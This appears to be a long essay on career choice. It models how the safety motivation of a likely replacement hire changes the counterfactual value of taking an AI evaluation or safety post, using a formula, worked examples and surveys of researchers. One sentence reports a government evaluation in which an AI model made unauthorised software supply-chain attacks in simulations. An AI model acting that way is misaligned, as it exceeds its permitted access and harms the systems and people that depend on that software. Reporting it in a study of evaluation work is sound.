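# How the safety motivation of the replacement hire changes the counterfactual impact of taking a job

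## Counterfactual impact and the person who would otherwise get the job

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. People who choose careers to do good use the idea to avoid the natural mistake of crediting a worker with everything the job produces. Desirable jobs usually attract several suitable applicants. If the person with the offer turns it down, the employer hires a replacement, who then does at least some of the same good. Nobody can know in advance who the replacement would be, so an estimate has to average over the likely candidates.

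In the usual illustration, from MacAskill's (2013) moral philosophy paper *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, a graduate named Sophie saves ten lives a week as a charity worker in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie went elsewhere, the charity would hire someone else. If the charity is good at choosing staff, that person would be slightly less efficient than Sophie and might save nine lives a week. Sophie's counterfactual impact is then one life a week.

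80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, presented this subtraction as a key idea in its early days and later apologised for making it look simpler than it is. According to its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the argument establishes only that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks. It does not establish how much smaller, and half of a large benefit is still large. The best applicant may be far better than the next one, and sometimes the employer finds no suitable substitute and leaves the post empty. The discussion below assumes that someone will fill the post, because a replacement's values can matter only if there is a replacement.

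Taking a job also affects where the unsuccessful applicant goes instead. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called the comparison between the hire and the replacement the "Simple Analysis" and pointed out that it leaves out a chain in which the applicant who loses one job takes another, displaces somebody there, and so on. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on an effective altruism forum, adds that people further down the chain are less and less likely to share the hire's priorities. If a tenth of the community shares them, the hire might count the distant links at about a tenth of their full value. The chain can matter a good deal for AI, since a disappointed applicant for a safety post might go on to speed up AI development. But a difference in motives first affects the work done in the job itself, so the analysis should start by comparing the hire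 with the replacement.

### When the replacement wants something else

Sophie and her replacement are both trying to save as many lives as they can, and one of them is a bit better at it. Because they share this goal, we can calculate Sophie's counterfactual impact by subtracting the number of lives her replacement would save from the number she would save.

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, another post on the same forum, has this condition in its title. Its advice is for charity staff, or for civil servants doing something uncontroversially good such as improving public health, and it excludes fields like party politics, where the next-best candidate could have very different values. Among people who agree, most of the gain comes from skill, as with a fundraiser who brings in $1 million where the next-best candidate would have raised $800,000. Some comes from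 ideas that colleagues would gladly adopt but had not thought of. MacAskill also drops the condition later in the same paper. The average worker in a lucrative career donates little, so nearly everything a philanthropist in such a career gives away is additional. Similarly, an altruistic engineer at a petrochemical company might find ways to keep emissions lower than the usual hire would.

Work that bears on catastrophic risk from AI looks more like party politics than public health, because very able people disagree about how seriously to take the risk. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling such risk, the term covers the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One prominent sceptic, cited in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), is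 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun would be a strong candidate for a job in AI, but someone worried about catastrophe would expect him to make some decisions differently than they would.

A "better" hire can be better in three separate qualities. Competence is the ability to do the ordinary work of the job, whatever the person's aims. Safety motivation is caring about preventing AI catastrophe enough to give up some progress on other goals. Judgment is skill at telling which risks are real, which actions reduce them, and when to press a point.

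Suppose that two evaluators, Ines and Tom, are equally good at testing AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Either would run the same tests on a new model and find that it sometimes gives useful help towards making a pathogen, and that two more weeks of testing would show how much. The launch is on Friday. Ines would ask for the two weeks. Tom thinks the danger is about as likely as Ines does, but he doesn't want to delay a launch over it, so he would report that the results are inconclusive and not ask for more time. Because the two differ in safety motivation, the company would get different recommendations from them despite equally competent testing.

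If Tom would happily give up the launch to prevent a catastrophe but thought the odd results came from a fault in the test, the reason he acts differently from Ines would be his judgment. He might be right, in which case Ines would have used up two weeks and some of her colleagues' patience for nothing. Someone who cares more about safety than the replacement would not necessarily do the job better.

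An employer that ranks applicants by competence ends up choosing between people of similar competence, but the ranking doesn't make their motives similar. In a competitive field, the first and second choices may therefore be about equally skilled but care about very different things.

### Choices that nobody can fully specify or check

Ines and Tom would affect the launch differently only because the recommendation is theirs to make. If a rule said that any useful help with a pathogen delays the release, Tom would have to delay it too. If a colleague went through the raw results, that colleague could ask for the two weeks if Tom didn't. A job's discretion is the range of decisions its holder can make that others will let stand. When discretion is small, a difference in motives makes little difference to what gets done. For example, two payroll administrators with opposite views about AI will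 pay the same people on the same day.

Rules and checks cover much safety work, but at least for now they don't seem to cover some of the most important decisions. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that it cannot yet give much detail in advance on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold, and that different actors may have very different views of good risk assessment. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate. The officer's listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

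Anthropic had to make one such call early in 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It noted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The model scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so these tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Someone had to choose how many people to ask and how to word the questions, and those choices shaped the evidence.

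METR, a nonprofit that designs tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, had reviewed the company's argument. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had come in since the model's release. The outside review did catch errors, which leaves a careless or indifferent employee less leeway. But METR published its findings in May, on a report from February, and its reviewers also relied on judgment. Judgments about later models have not been much more clear-cut. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could not yet stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel biological or chemical weapon.

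Most employees contribute to decisions like these without making them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whose view prevailed. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company calls critical, but it has not said who made that decision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. A job title is therefore weak evidence of how much discretion the job carries.

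### What the three kinds of employer do

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Some of their jobs are safety jobs, whose stated purpose is to reduce risk from AI. These include alignment research (getting models to do what people intend), evaluation, drafting release policies, and security work to prevent model theft. Far more are capability jobs, whose ordinary work makes AI systems more powerful or the company more successful. 80,000 Hours counts most research and engineering as capability jobs, along with sales, fundraising and human resources.

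People in both groups face choices that are hard to specify. An alignment researcher decides which of many possible failures to look for. An evaluator decides how hard to push a model before concluding that it cannot do something. A senior capability researcher may notice an alarming result in passing and have to decide whether to raise it. A designer or recruiter at the same company will face such choices much less often.

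Government AI institutes study and test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and access to leading models before their release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive only about US$10 million in 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar bodies. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

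With so little time, the staff's choice of what to test matters a great deal. They also decide what to compare a model with and how plainly to write up a worrying result. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Someone at the institute had to decide that this behaviour was worth simulating. The institute has released a tool that reduces some of this discretion. It keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough, so a rule can now partly determine how long to test, which an evaluator would otherwise decide alone.

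Standards committees write technical documents on how to test an AI system, what records to keep and how to manage its risks. The standards organisations ISO and IEC jointly run the main international committee for AI, and a European committee drafts standards to support the European Union's AI Act. Many members are experts who keep their posts at companies, agencies or universities, so the "job" is often a part-time committee seat. Members mostly have influence over wording. For example, a clause saying that a developer "shall" test for some danger creates a requirement, while "should" makes it only a recommendation. Committees work by consensus, which limits any one member's influence, but a member who knows the subject and attends regularly can still change a draft. This work may become more important. Anthropic suggests that standards bodies and auditors could hold private AI developers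 to high standards through voluntary arrangements until governments regulate them.

All three kinds of employer, then, have jobs in which two equally competent people could do the ordinary work equally well but make different decisions about risk. How much does it help if the person who cares more about preventing catastrophe takes such a job instead of the other, and when does it make things worse?

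The analysis starts with a formula that separates doing the work better from making different choices. It then considers evidence on what the likely replacement would care about, how much purpose the two people share, how much discretion the job allows, and whether the hire's own concern will last and rest on good judgment. The worked cases cover jobs whose ordinary work may do harm, safety jobs at frontier AI companies, and posts in government agencies and on standards committees. The analysis ends with what the evidence supports and which questions remain open.

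## How to calculate what a difference in motivation adds

Suppose Ines has been offered the evaluator's job and wants to estimate her counterfactual impact over a year. The formula derived here does the subtraction one part at a time. It is bookkeeping devised for this purpose, not an established result. Economists and political scientists who study delegation have worked on a closely related problem, and their results help show where the formula can give misleading answers.

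### The formula

Most of a year in the job goes on ordinary work, such as running tests and writing reports. Let b be the value of a year of this work at a standard level of competence, and let c be a person's competence, so that someone with c = 1.1 gets 10% more done than someone with c = 1. Ines's ordinary work is then worth b times her competence, c_h, and the replacement's is worth b times theirs, c_r. The difference is the output term:

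b(c_h − c_r)

The job also involves decisions in which safety conflicts with another goal, such as launching on Friday. Let N be the number of these decisions per year, and f the share in which the job-holder's choice stands. In the rest, a rule or a manager determines the outcome, so it is the same whoever has the job. That leaves N·f decisions per year that depend on the job-holder, and in each the safer choice is better than the alternative by an amount L.

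The probability that someone makes the safer choice depends on whether they act on safety motivation. It is p_s if they do and p_u if they don't. Usually p_u is well above zero, because people who rarely think about catastrophe still have reasons to delay a faulty product. p_s is below one, because motivated people sometimes misread the evidence or decide it's the wrong time to object.

Ines cares about safety now, but she can't be certain that she will still act on it after two years of launches and colleagues who want to get on with things. Let r be the chance that she does. Her chance of making the safer choice is an average over the two possibilities:

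r·p_s + (1 − r)·p_u = p_u + r(p_s − p_u)

The replacement might also be of either type. Let m be the chance that they act on safety motivation, which depends on who applies and whom the employer prefers. Their chance of making the safer choice is:

p_u + m(p_s − p_u)

Subtracting the replacement's chance from Ines's removes the p_u that both contain and leaves (r − m)(p_s − p_u). Multiplying by the number of decisions that depend on the job-holder, N·f, and by the value of each safer choice, L, gives the decision term. The whole estimate is then:

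Value added per year = b(c_h − c_r) + N·f·(r − m)·(p_s − p_u)·L

The parts of the decision term multiply, so any one of them can make it zero. If the job carries no discretion, f is zero and Ines's motives make no difference. If the job's problems are so obvious that anyone would act on them, p_s equals p_u. If the other finalists care as much about safety as Ines does, r equals m.

### A worked example

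The numbers below are invented. With L set to 1, the answer is in units of one safer choice, so a year of ordinary work at standard competence is worth two safer choices.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Value of a year's ordinary work at standard competence | 2 |
| c_h and c_r | Competence of the hire and of the replacement | 1.1 and 1.0 |
| N | Decisions a year in which safety conflicts with another goal | 20 |
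| f | Share in which the job-holder's choice stands | 0.3 |
| p_s − p_u | How much acting on safety motivation raises the chance of the safer choice | 0.25 |
| r | Chance that the hire acts on safety motivation | 0.8 |
| m | Chance that the replacement does | 0.3 or 0.7 |
| L | Value of one safer choice | 1 |

The output term is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Ines's choice stands in 20 × 0.3 = 6 decisions. If m is 0.3, she is 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5 percentage points more likely than the replacement to make the safer choice in each. The decision term is then 6 × 0.125 = 0.75. If m is 0.7, the gap is 2.5 points and the decision term is 6 × 0.025 = 0.15.

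Ines's total is therefore 0.95 in one case and 0.35 in the other, although she and the job are the same in both. Her concern accounts for nearly four-fifths of her impact when few of the other candidates share it, but her slightly better ordinary work matters more when most of them do. The two terms are equal when m is two-thirds. If m is higher than r, the decision term is negative, and Ines would do more good by leaving the job to someone more reliably concerned, unless her better ordinary work outweighed the difference.

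Even in the favourable case, Ines would change less than one decision a year. She and the replacement would agree on most decisions, and others would overrule either of them on most of the rest. Someone who assumes she would be the only cautious person involved is likely to overestimate how many decisions she would change.

The example assumes a small gap in competence, but the gap could be much larger. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, discussed hiring at organisations that work on problems such as AI safety. He thought the top candidate might plausibly have twice the impact of the marginal one. If competence explained the whole difference, c_h and the output term would both be 2, and the output term would be well over twice the larger decision term. But motivation probably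 explains some of it. Todd also reported a general sense in the field that researchers who really care about making AI safe pick much more effective topics than those who only find the subject interesting. Choosing a topic is a decision, so its value belongs in the decision term. Ines should measure c by how well someone does a given task, or she will count the benefit of her motives twice.

### When decisions differ in importance

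The formula gives every decision the same value and the job-holder the same say in each. In practice, managers tend to keep the important decisions for themselves. Suppose that ten of Ines's decisions are minor, worth 0.2 each, and that her choice stands in half of them. The other ten are worth 1.8 each, and her choice stands in a tenth of them. The average value is still 1 and the average share is still 0.3, but with m at 0.3 the decision term falls from 0.75 to 0.35. Ines therefore needs to multiply f by L for each kind of decision and add the results, because multiplying the two averages gives too high a figure when she has more say over minor decisions than important ones.

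A rare decision may outweigh all the others. Suppose each year there is a 5% chance of one worth 100 ordinary decisions. With the other quantities unchanged, it adds about 0.19 to the decision term. If it is worth 10,000 ordinary decisions, it adds about 19, and the rest of the estimate hardly matters. But such an important decision would probably go to the chief executive, so f might be close to zero. The danger might also be so obvious that Tom would delay the launch too. Someone who wants the job can get almost any answer by picking a large enough L without lowering f. It is safer to estimate the rare decision separately, asking who would make it and how the job-holder could affect it.

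### The ally principle

In theories of delegation, a principal who lacks the time or knowledge to make a decision hands it to an agent, as a legislature does when it lets an agency write regulations. According to the ally principle, the principal does best with the agent whose preferences are closest to her own. In Ines's case, the relevant principal is anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe and is wondering whether Ines or the replacement should make the decision. The employer is not the relevant principal because it may care more about Friday's launch than Ines does.

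*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes the standard example, which comes from a 1984 paper by Bengt Holmström. The agent knows the facts and the principal doesn't. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the decision taken and the one the facts call for. The agent always prefers a decision that is a fixed distance from the one the facts call for, and this distance is the agent's bias.

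Suppose the facts justify a certain number of extra weeks of testing, and an evaluator with full discretion always allows k weeks fewer. The principal loses k² each time. The loss is 9 for a bias of three weeks and 1 for a bias of one week, so replacing the first evaluator with the second reduces the loss by 8. Removing the last week of bias would reduce it by only 1 more. By this measure, keeping out someone who cares very little about safety matters much more than choosing between two people who both care a good deal. The loss is the same in either direction, so an evaluator who always asks for three weeks too many also causes a loss of 9.

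Because the loss is squared, Ines should work out what each likely replacement would do and average the resulting losses, instead of imagining one replacement with average views. If the replacement is equally likely to have a bias of zero or four weeks, the expected loss is 8, halfway between 0 and 16. Using the average bias of two weeks would give a loss of only 4. The formula averages over results, but with only two types it can't distinguish someone who is mildly indifferent from someone who is actively hostile to caution.

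Holmström's example also casts doubt on using the same f for both people. The principal in it can limit which decisions the agent may take, and Anesi and Seidmann note that less biased agents get more discretion. An employer is also a principal, and if it cares less about safety than Ines does, then she is the biased one from its point of view, and it may give her less discretion than it would give Tom. In Anesi and Seidmann's own version, which has a finite number of possible situations, the agent's range of choices typically stays the same size as bias grows a little and then shrinks at certain critical points. An employee might likewise keep the employer's trust for some time and then suddenly lose much of it.

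How often each person's choice stands can change the estimate a lot. Take p_s as 0.65 and p_u as 0.4, and suppose that whoever overrules the job-holder makes the safer choice 40% of the time. Ines has a 0.6 chance of making the safer choice, and the replacement, with m at 0.3, has a 0.475 chance. If the replacement's choice stands in six decisions, they add 6 × (0.475 − 0.4) = 0.45 safer choices compared with being overruled in all six. If Ines's choice also stands in six, she adds 6 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.2, and the difference between them is 0.75, as before. If hers stands in only four, she adds 0.8 and the difference falls to 0.35. If it stands in only two, she adds 0.4, slightly less than the replacement. A hire who cares more about safety can therefore do less for it than a moderately concerned one if she is overruled more often.

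### When a less like-minded person does better

*The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) summarises earlier findings, by Bendor and Meirowitz among others, that the ally principle holds when agents are fully informed and differ only in their preferences. It can fail if some agents are more capable than others or don't know all the facts. In the testing example, an unbiased evaluator whose estimates of the right delay have a standard deviation of two weeks produces an average loss of 4. An evaluator who reads the evidence perfectly but always allows one week too few produces a loss of only 1. A principal who cares about safety should therefore prefer the second evaluator, and should give candidates' judgment as much attention as their motivation.

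The exact numbers in such examples are not very reliable. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that many results in this literature depend on assuming that the outcome is equally uncertain whichever policy the agent picks. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a choice between launching a new AI model and holding it back for a month. Tests of the ally principle on real governments have also given mixed results, according to Jo. Epstein and O'Halloran found that the US Congress delegates less when the other party holds the presidency, as the principle would suggest, but Volden found no such pattern in state welfare programmes. These tests are indirect because researchers have no good measure of what agencies want.

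A principal can tolerate larger differences in values when she delegates a narrower range of decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when people should delegate to AI systems, starting from human cases such as a financial adviser who charges fees that the client would rather not pay. It proves that a principal should be willing to hand over any decision only if her values and the agent's are nearly the same. For a particular kind of decision, an agent with noticeably different values can still be the better choice if the agent knows more or has options that the principal lacks. Tom could be an excellent person to decide how to run a difficult test, but it would be riskier to put him in charge of whatever safety questions come up.

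Some principals gain when an agent's opinion differs from their own, because the difference leads the agent to investigate more. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a president choosing a minister to decide between two policies. Everyone wants the right policy, which is worth 1, while the wrong one is worth 0. The minister can find out which is right, but the effort lowers his own payoff. Suppose it lowers his payoff by 0.3 and the president is 80% sure of one policy. A minister who agrees with her expects 0.8 from adopting that policy immediately and 0.7 from investigating first, so he doesn't investigate. A minister who thinks the odds are even expects 0.5 without investigating and 0.7 if he investigates, so he does. His effort doesn't lower the president's payoff, so she can expect 0.8 from the minister who agrees with her and 1 from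 the one who is unsure.

In the fuller model, ministers also choose what to look for, and their existing opinions influence that choice. The best minister then leans the same way as the president, but less strongly. Similarly, an evaluator who is already certain that a new AI model is dangerous may see little point in another week of tests, and write a less informative report than a colleague who is worried but unsure. If Ines is already certain, her p_s may be lower than the strength of her concern suggests.

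*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) considers a related question about officials such as police officers and social workers, who try to decide correctly mainly because they care about the outcome. It concludes that such officials should be biased, sometimes in favour of the people they deal with and sometimes against them. An earlier version (2004) explains why. A patient who may need heart surgery wants it only if it is necessary, so a doctor who cares about the patient will work hard at an accurate diagnosis. Someone who has cheated on their taxes, however, wants the tax office to make a mistake. Taxpayers as a group gain more when a guilty person escapes investigation than when an innocent one does, so an inspector who sympathised with them would have little reason to be accurate, and a somewhat hostile inspector would work harder.

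Complaints are also one-sided, because people who lose from an official's mistake will point it out and people who gain from it will keep quiet. Prendergast found that this too can make hostile officials preferable. AI evaluation resembles tax inspection in both respects. A developer that hopes to launch soon would rather the evaluator didn't find a problem, and it will dispute a false alarm much more energetically than a missed danger. An evaluator who is a little more suspicious of developers than the evidence warrants may therefore catch more problems than a neutral one would. But this argument supports suspicion only as far as it makes the evaluator check more carefully, so it doesn't favor someone who reports every model as dangerous without checking.

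Employers don't necessarily attract people with the bias they need. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* predicts that when an employer can't observe applicants' preferences, and those preferences vary enough, jobs of this kind will attract the people the employer most wants and the people it least wants, but not those in between. If something similar happens in AI safety, dividing candidates into two types may be less crude than it looks, and the replacement could be very different from the average applicant.

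### Colleagues who push the other way

A job-holder's choices also depend on the people above and below them. Jo modelled an agency in which a subordinate proposes a policy and a boss can change it, but only by spending time and effort. Suppose a new AI model needs ten extra days of testing, the subordinate wants none, and the boss will accept any proposal within four days of what she wants because changing it isn't worth the effort. If she wants ten days, the subordinate proposes six and she accepts. If she wants fourteen, the subordinate proposes ten, so the AI model gets the testing it needs only because she wants more than is necessary.

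So wanting a bit more caution than is ideal could be an advantage if Ines would be managing people who care less than she does, but it would make things worse if her team is already too cautious. In the model, a junior employee can also have a real effect. When a subordinate and their boss want similar enough policies, the subordinate gets exactly what they want, because intervening isn't worth the effort for the boss. When overruling people is difficult, f can be high even for someone who formally only makes recommendations.

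### The objection that replaceability is too hard to model

This calculation requires many estimates, and 80,000 Hours has argued that it usually doesn't deserve much weight. By 2015 the organisation had seen people misuse its early advice, either to justify taking potentially harmful jobs because someone else would do the same harm, or to decide against valuable jobs because someone else would do the same good. It worried that it had discouraged people from applying to places where they would have done a lot of good, including its own office, and thought it might have been better not to draw attention to what a replacement would do. It recommended either researching the particular situation, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, or relying on more reliable considerations, such as how well the job suits you, whether the organisation does important work,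 and what skills and connections you would gain.

80,000 Hours repeated the objection when it revised its advice on frontier AI companies in 2024, writing that replaceability is "usually too hard to model to be considered as an important factor". It added that a job offer is some reason to think that you would do the work better than the next person. The offer is evidence about c_h and c_r, since employers try to pick whoever will perform best. It is much weaker evidence about r and m, because an employer that doesn't select for safety motivation could easily prefer a candidate who has less of it.

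If Ines's estimates of N, f, p_s − p_u and r − m are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and all four errors go the same way, the decision term of 0.75 could be as low as 0.05 or as high as 12. If the errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel, but she should still expect to be wrong by a factor of about four. She might even have the sign of r − m wrong. The formula also leaves out the chance that the employer finds nobody suitable. If there is a 20% chance that the job would stay empty, the output term rises from 0.2 to 0.6, because in those cases all of Ines's ordinary work is additional. That increase is larger than the whole decision term when m is 0.7.

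These are good reasons to distrust a single figure, but they don't show that differences in motivation are unimportant. 80,000 Hours itself kept the argument for cases where a hire would do something the usual hire wouldn't. Its example was a journalist who covers neglected social issues. If other journalists would have written about something else, those stories very likely wouldn't have appeared without her. Ines's two weeks of extra testing likewise wouldn't have happened without her. People who have lowered their estimate of what they would achieve because they are replaceable may therefore have reason to raise it again once they consider how their motives differ from the replacement's.

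Ines only needs to know whether her impact would be larger than that of her best alternative, and a rough range is sometimes enough for that. The table shows the total value added for different values of m and f, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance that the replacement acts on safety motivation (m) | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
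| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

If Ines's best alternative is worth 0.1 a year, she should take the evaluator's job unless she thinks the replacement is very likely to share her concern. If the alternative is worth 5, she should turn the job down whatever she believes about m and f, because the job would be worth only 4.2 even with f at 1 and m at 0. She would then have no reason to research the other candidates further.

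Suppose instead that the alternative is worth 0.5. The break-even value of m makes the two jobs equally good. With f at 0.3, the output term falls 0.3 short of the alternative, and the decision term makes up the difference when m is 0.6. Ines only has to judge whether m is below 0.6, not whether it is 0.35 or 0.45. But if her choices would stand only a tenth of the time, the break-even value drops to 0.2, and she would need to be confident that hardly any of the likely replacements would act on the risk.

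Her estimate of the alternative will also be uncertain, so if either job comes out only slightly ahead, that should count for little against considerations such as fit. But she can use the calculation to work out what to ask before she decides. She could ask a current evaluator how often the company follows the team's recommendations, and the hiring manager what the other finalists have worked on. Those answers would help her much more than a more precise value for b.

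## How to estimate what the replacement would care about

Raising m from 0.3 to 0.7 cut Ines's decision term from 0.75 to 0.15, so her estimate depends heavily on people she has probably never met. She can still get a usable figure by working out who could realistically get the job, picking a base rate for people like them, and adjusting it for who applies, what the employer screens for and what the job pays. She then checks the result against how people who previously held the job behaved.

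It helps to split m in two. Let s be the chance that the replacement cares enough about preventing catastrophe to want to give something up for it, and a the chance that someone who cares this much follows through at work. Then m = s × a. Ines already cares, so her r of 0.8 is simply her own a. Unless she has some reason to think she would hold out better than other worried people, she should use 0.8 for them too. The gap between her and the replacement is then:

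r − m = 0.8 × (1 − s)

Now she only has to estimate s. If half of the likely replacements care as much as she does, the gap is 0.4.

### The people who could actually get the job

Ines needs to know about the few people the employer might hire if she said no, since most AI researchers will never apply for the job and most of those who apply won't come close to getting it. The hiring manager may be willing to tell her whether there is a second choice, whether that person already works at the company, and whether the company would reopen the search instead. She can also look up the backgrounds of people who recently joined the team.

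Suppose Ines learns that there is a 50% chance the job would go to an engineer from a product team, a 30% chance it would go to a recent graduate of an AI safety fellowship, and a 20% chance it would go to an academic. If she puts their chances of acting on safety motivation at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, then m is 0.10 + 0.21 + 0.06 = 0.37. The product engineer gets the most weight, although the fellowship graduate may be the only rival Ines knows personally.

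Self-selection can make a small group very different from the profession it comes from. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was in the 40–60% band. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The wording differed a little and AI had advanced in between, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. A job advertisement that mentions catastrophic risk may similarly affect who applies.

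### Base rates from surveys of researchers

The best-known figure is now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

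The probability someone assigns to a risk doesn't show how motivated they are to prevent it, though. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example of very little thought. Someone who fits that description is unlikely to delay a launch over the risk, whatever probability they give. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs.

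More recent surveys give very different impressions depending on the question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Of these, 77% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", so at least a fifth of the sample seems to have agreed with both. Someone can easily think that researchers in general should be concerned without planning to do anything about the risks themselves.

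O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, got a much lower figure by asking researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, about three-quarters of them at universities or research organisations. In response, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment or control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use. This question misses people whose second-biggest worry is catastrophe, who might still delay a launch. The response rate was also low, about 4% by AI Impacts' count.

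For Ines, s is probably closer to 7% than to 77%, because it should count only people who care enough about safety to give something up for it. A base rate of about 10% seems reasonable for AI researchers in general in 2024, though anything from 5% to 20% would fit these surveys.

People already at frontier companies may differ from the rest of the profession. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Twenty of them considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All the participants from frontier companies had thought about it and said they discussed it regularly at work, while academics had often given it little thought. Some participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for these companies.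 The interviewers found many participants through publications on the subject or personal contacts, so 20 out of 25 can't serve as a base rate. But the interviews suggest that a figure for the whole profession is too low for a frontier company's staff.

Someone can believe that AI will soon be very powerful without being cautious about it. In the O'Donovan survey, 5% of researchers who thought human-level general AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. But the first group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A "deep believer" on Ines's shortlist could therefore be more eager than anyone else to launch on Friday.

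Surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks in late 2025. The experts thought that 18 of those risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. But their examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which falls far short of human extinction. An evaluator who expects losses like that from cyberattacks might insist on more security testing but see no need to spend two weeks testing whether a model can help with pathogens. So Ines should ask what the replacement would do about the specific risks her job involves.

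### Why worried people may still not act

Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, but an evaluator who asks for two weeks of extra testing can lose the goodwill of everyone waiting for the launch. People who sincerely fear a catastrophe may also think their own decision is too small to affect it, or that a rival would release a similar model anyway. Others may be saving their influence for a more important dispute. These are all reasons to set *a* below one.

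What people at the companies have said and done this year shows the difference. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff choose moderate language for the press but express fear in other settings. Giving up his job is strong evidence about his motives. The colleagues he described stayed, but some of them may have thought they could do more good from inside, so staying doesn't show that they are indifferent. Ines also can't tell from their fear alone what they would do about a launch.

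### Whether concern has spread since 2024

Concern about AI risk has probably spread, at least inside the frontier companies. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, so concern is clearly not confined to people with safety jobs. After Coxon resigned, another senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

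There are also signs of change outside the companies. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers questioned in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

This is better evidence about s than about a. The July statement calls for a government to help create the means of slowing everyone down, but doesn't commit any signatory to delaying their own company's next model. A researcher can likewise favour a general slowdown because they wouldn't have to slow down alone. Trends are also hard to measure when surveys use different questions. AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions since 2016, and respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was at least 5% in every round up to 2023. But it had not published its 2024 results when it wrote the FAQ.

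Ines should still raise her base rate for anyone who already works at a frontier company, perhaps to 20% now if 10% was about right for the profession in 2024.

### Who applies, and whom the employer prefers

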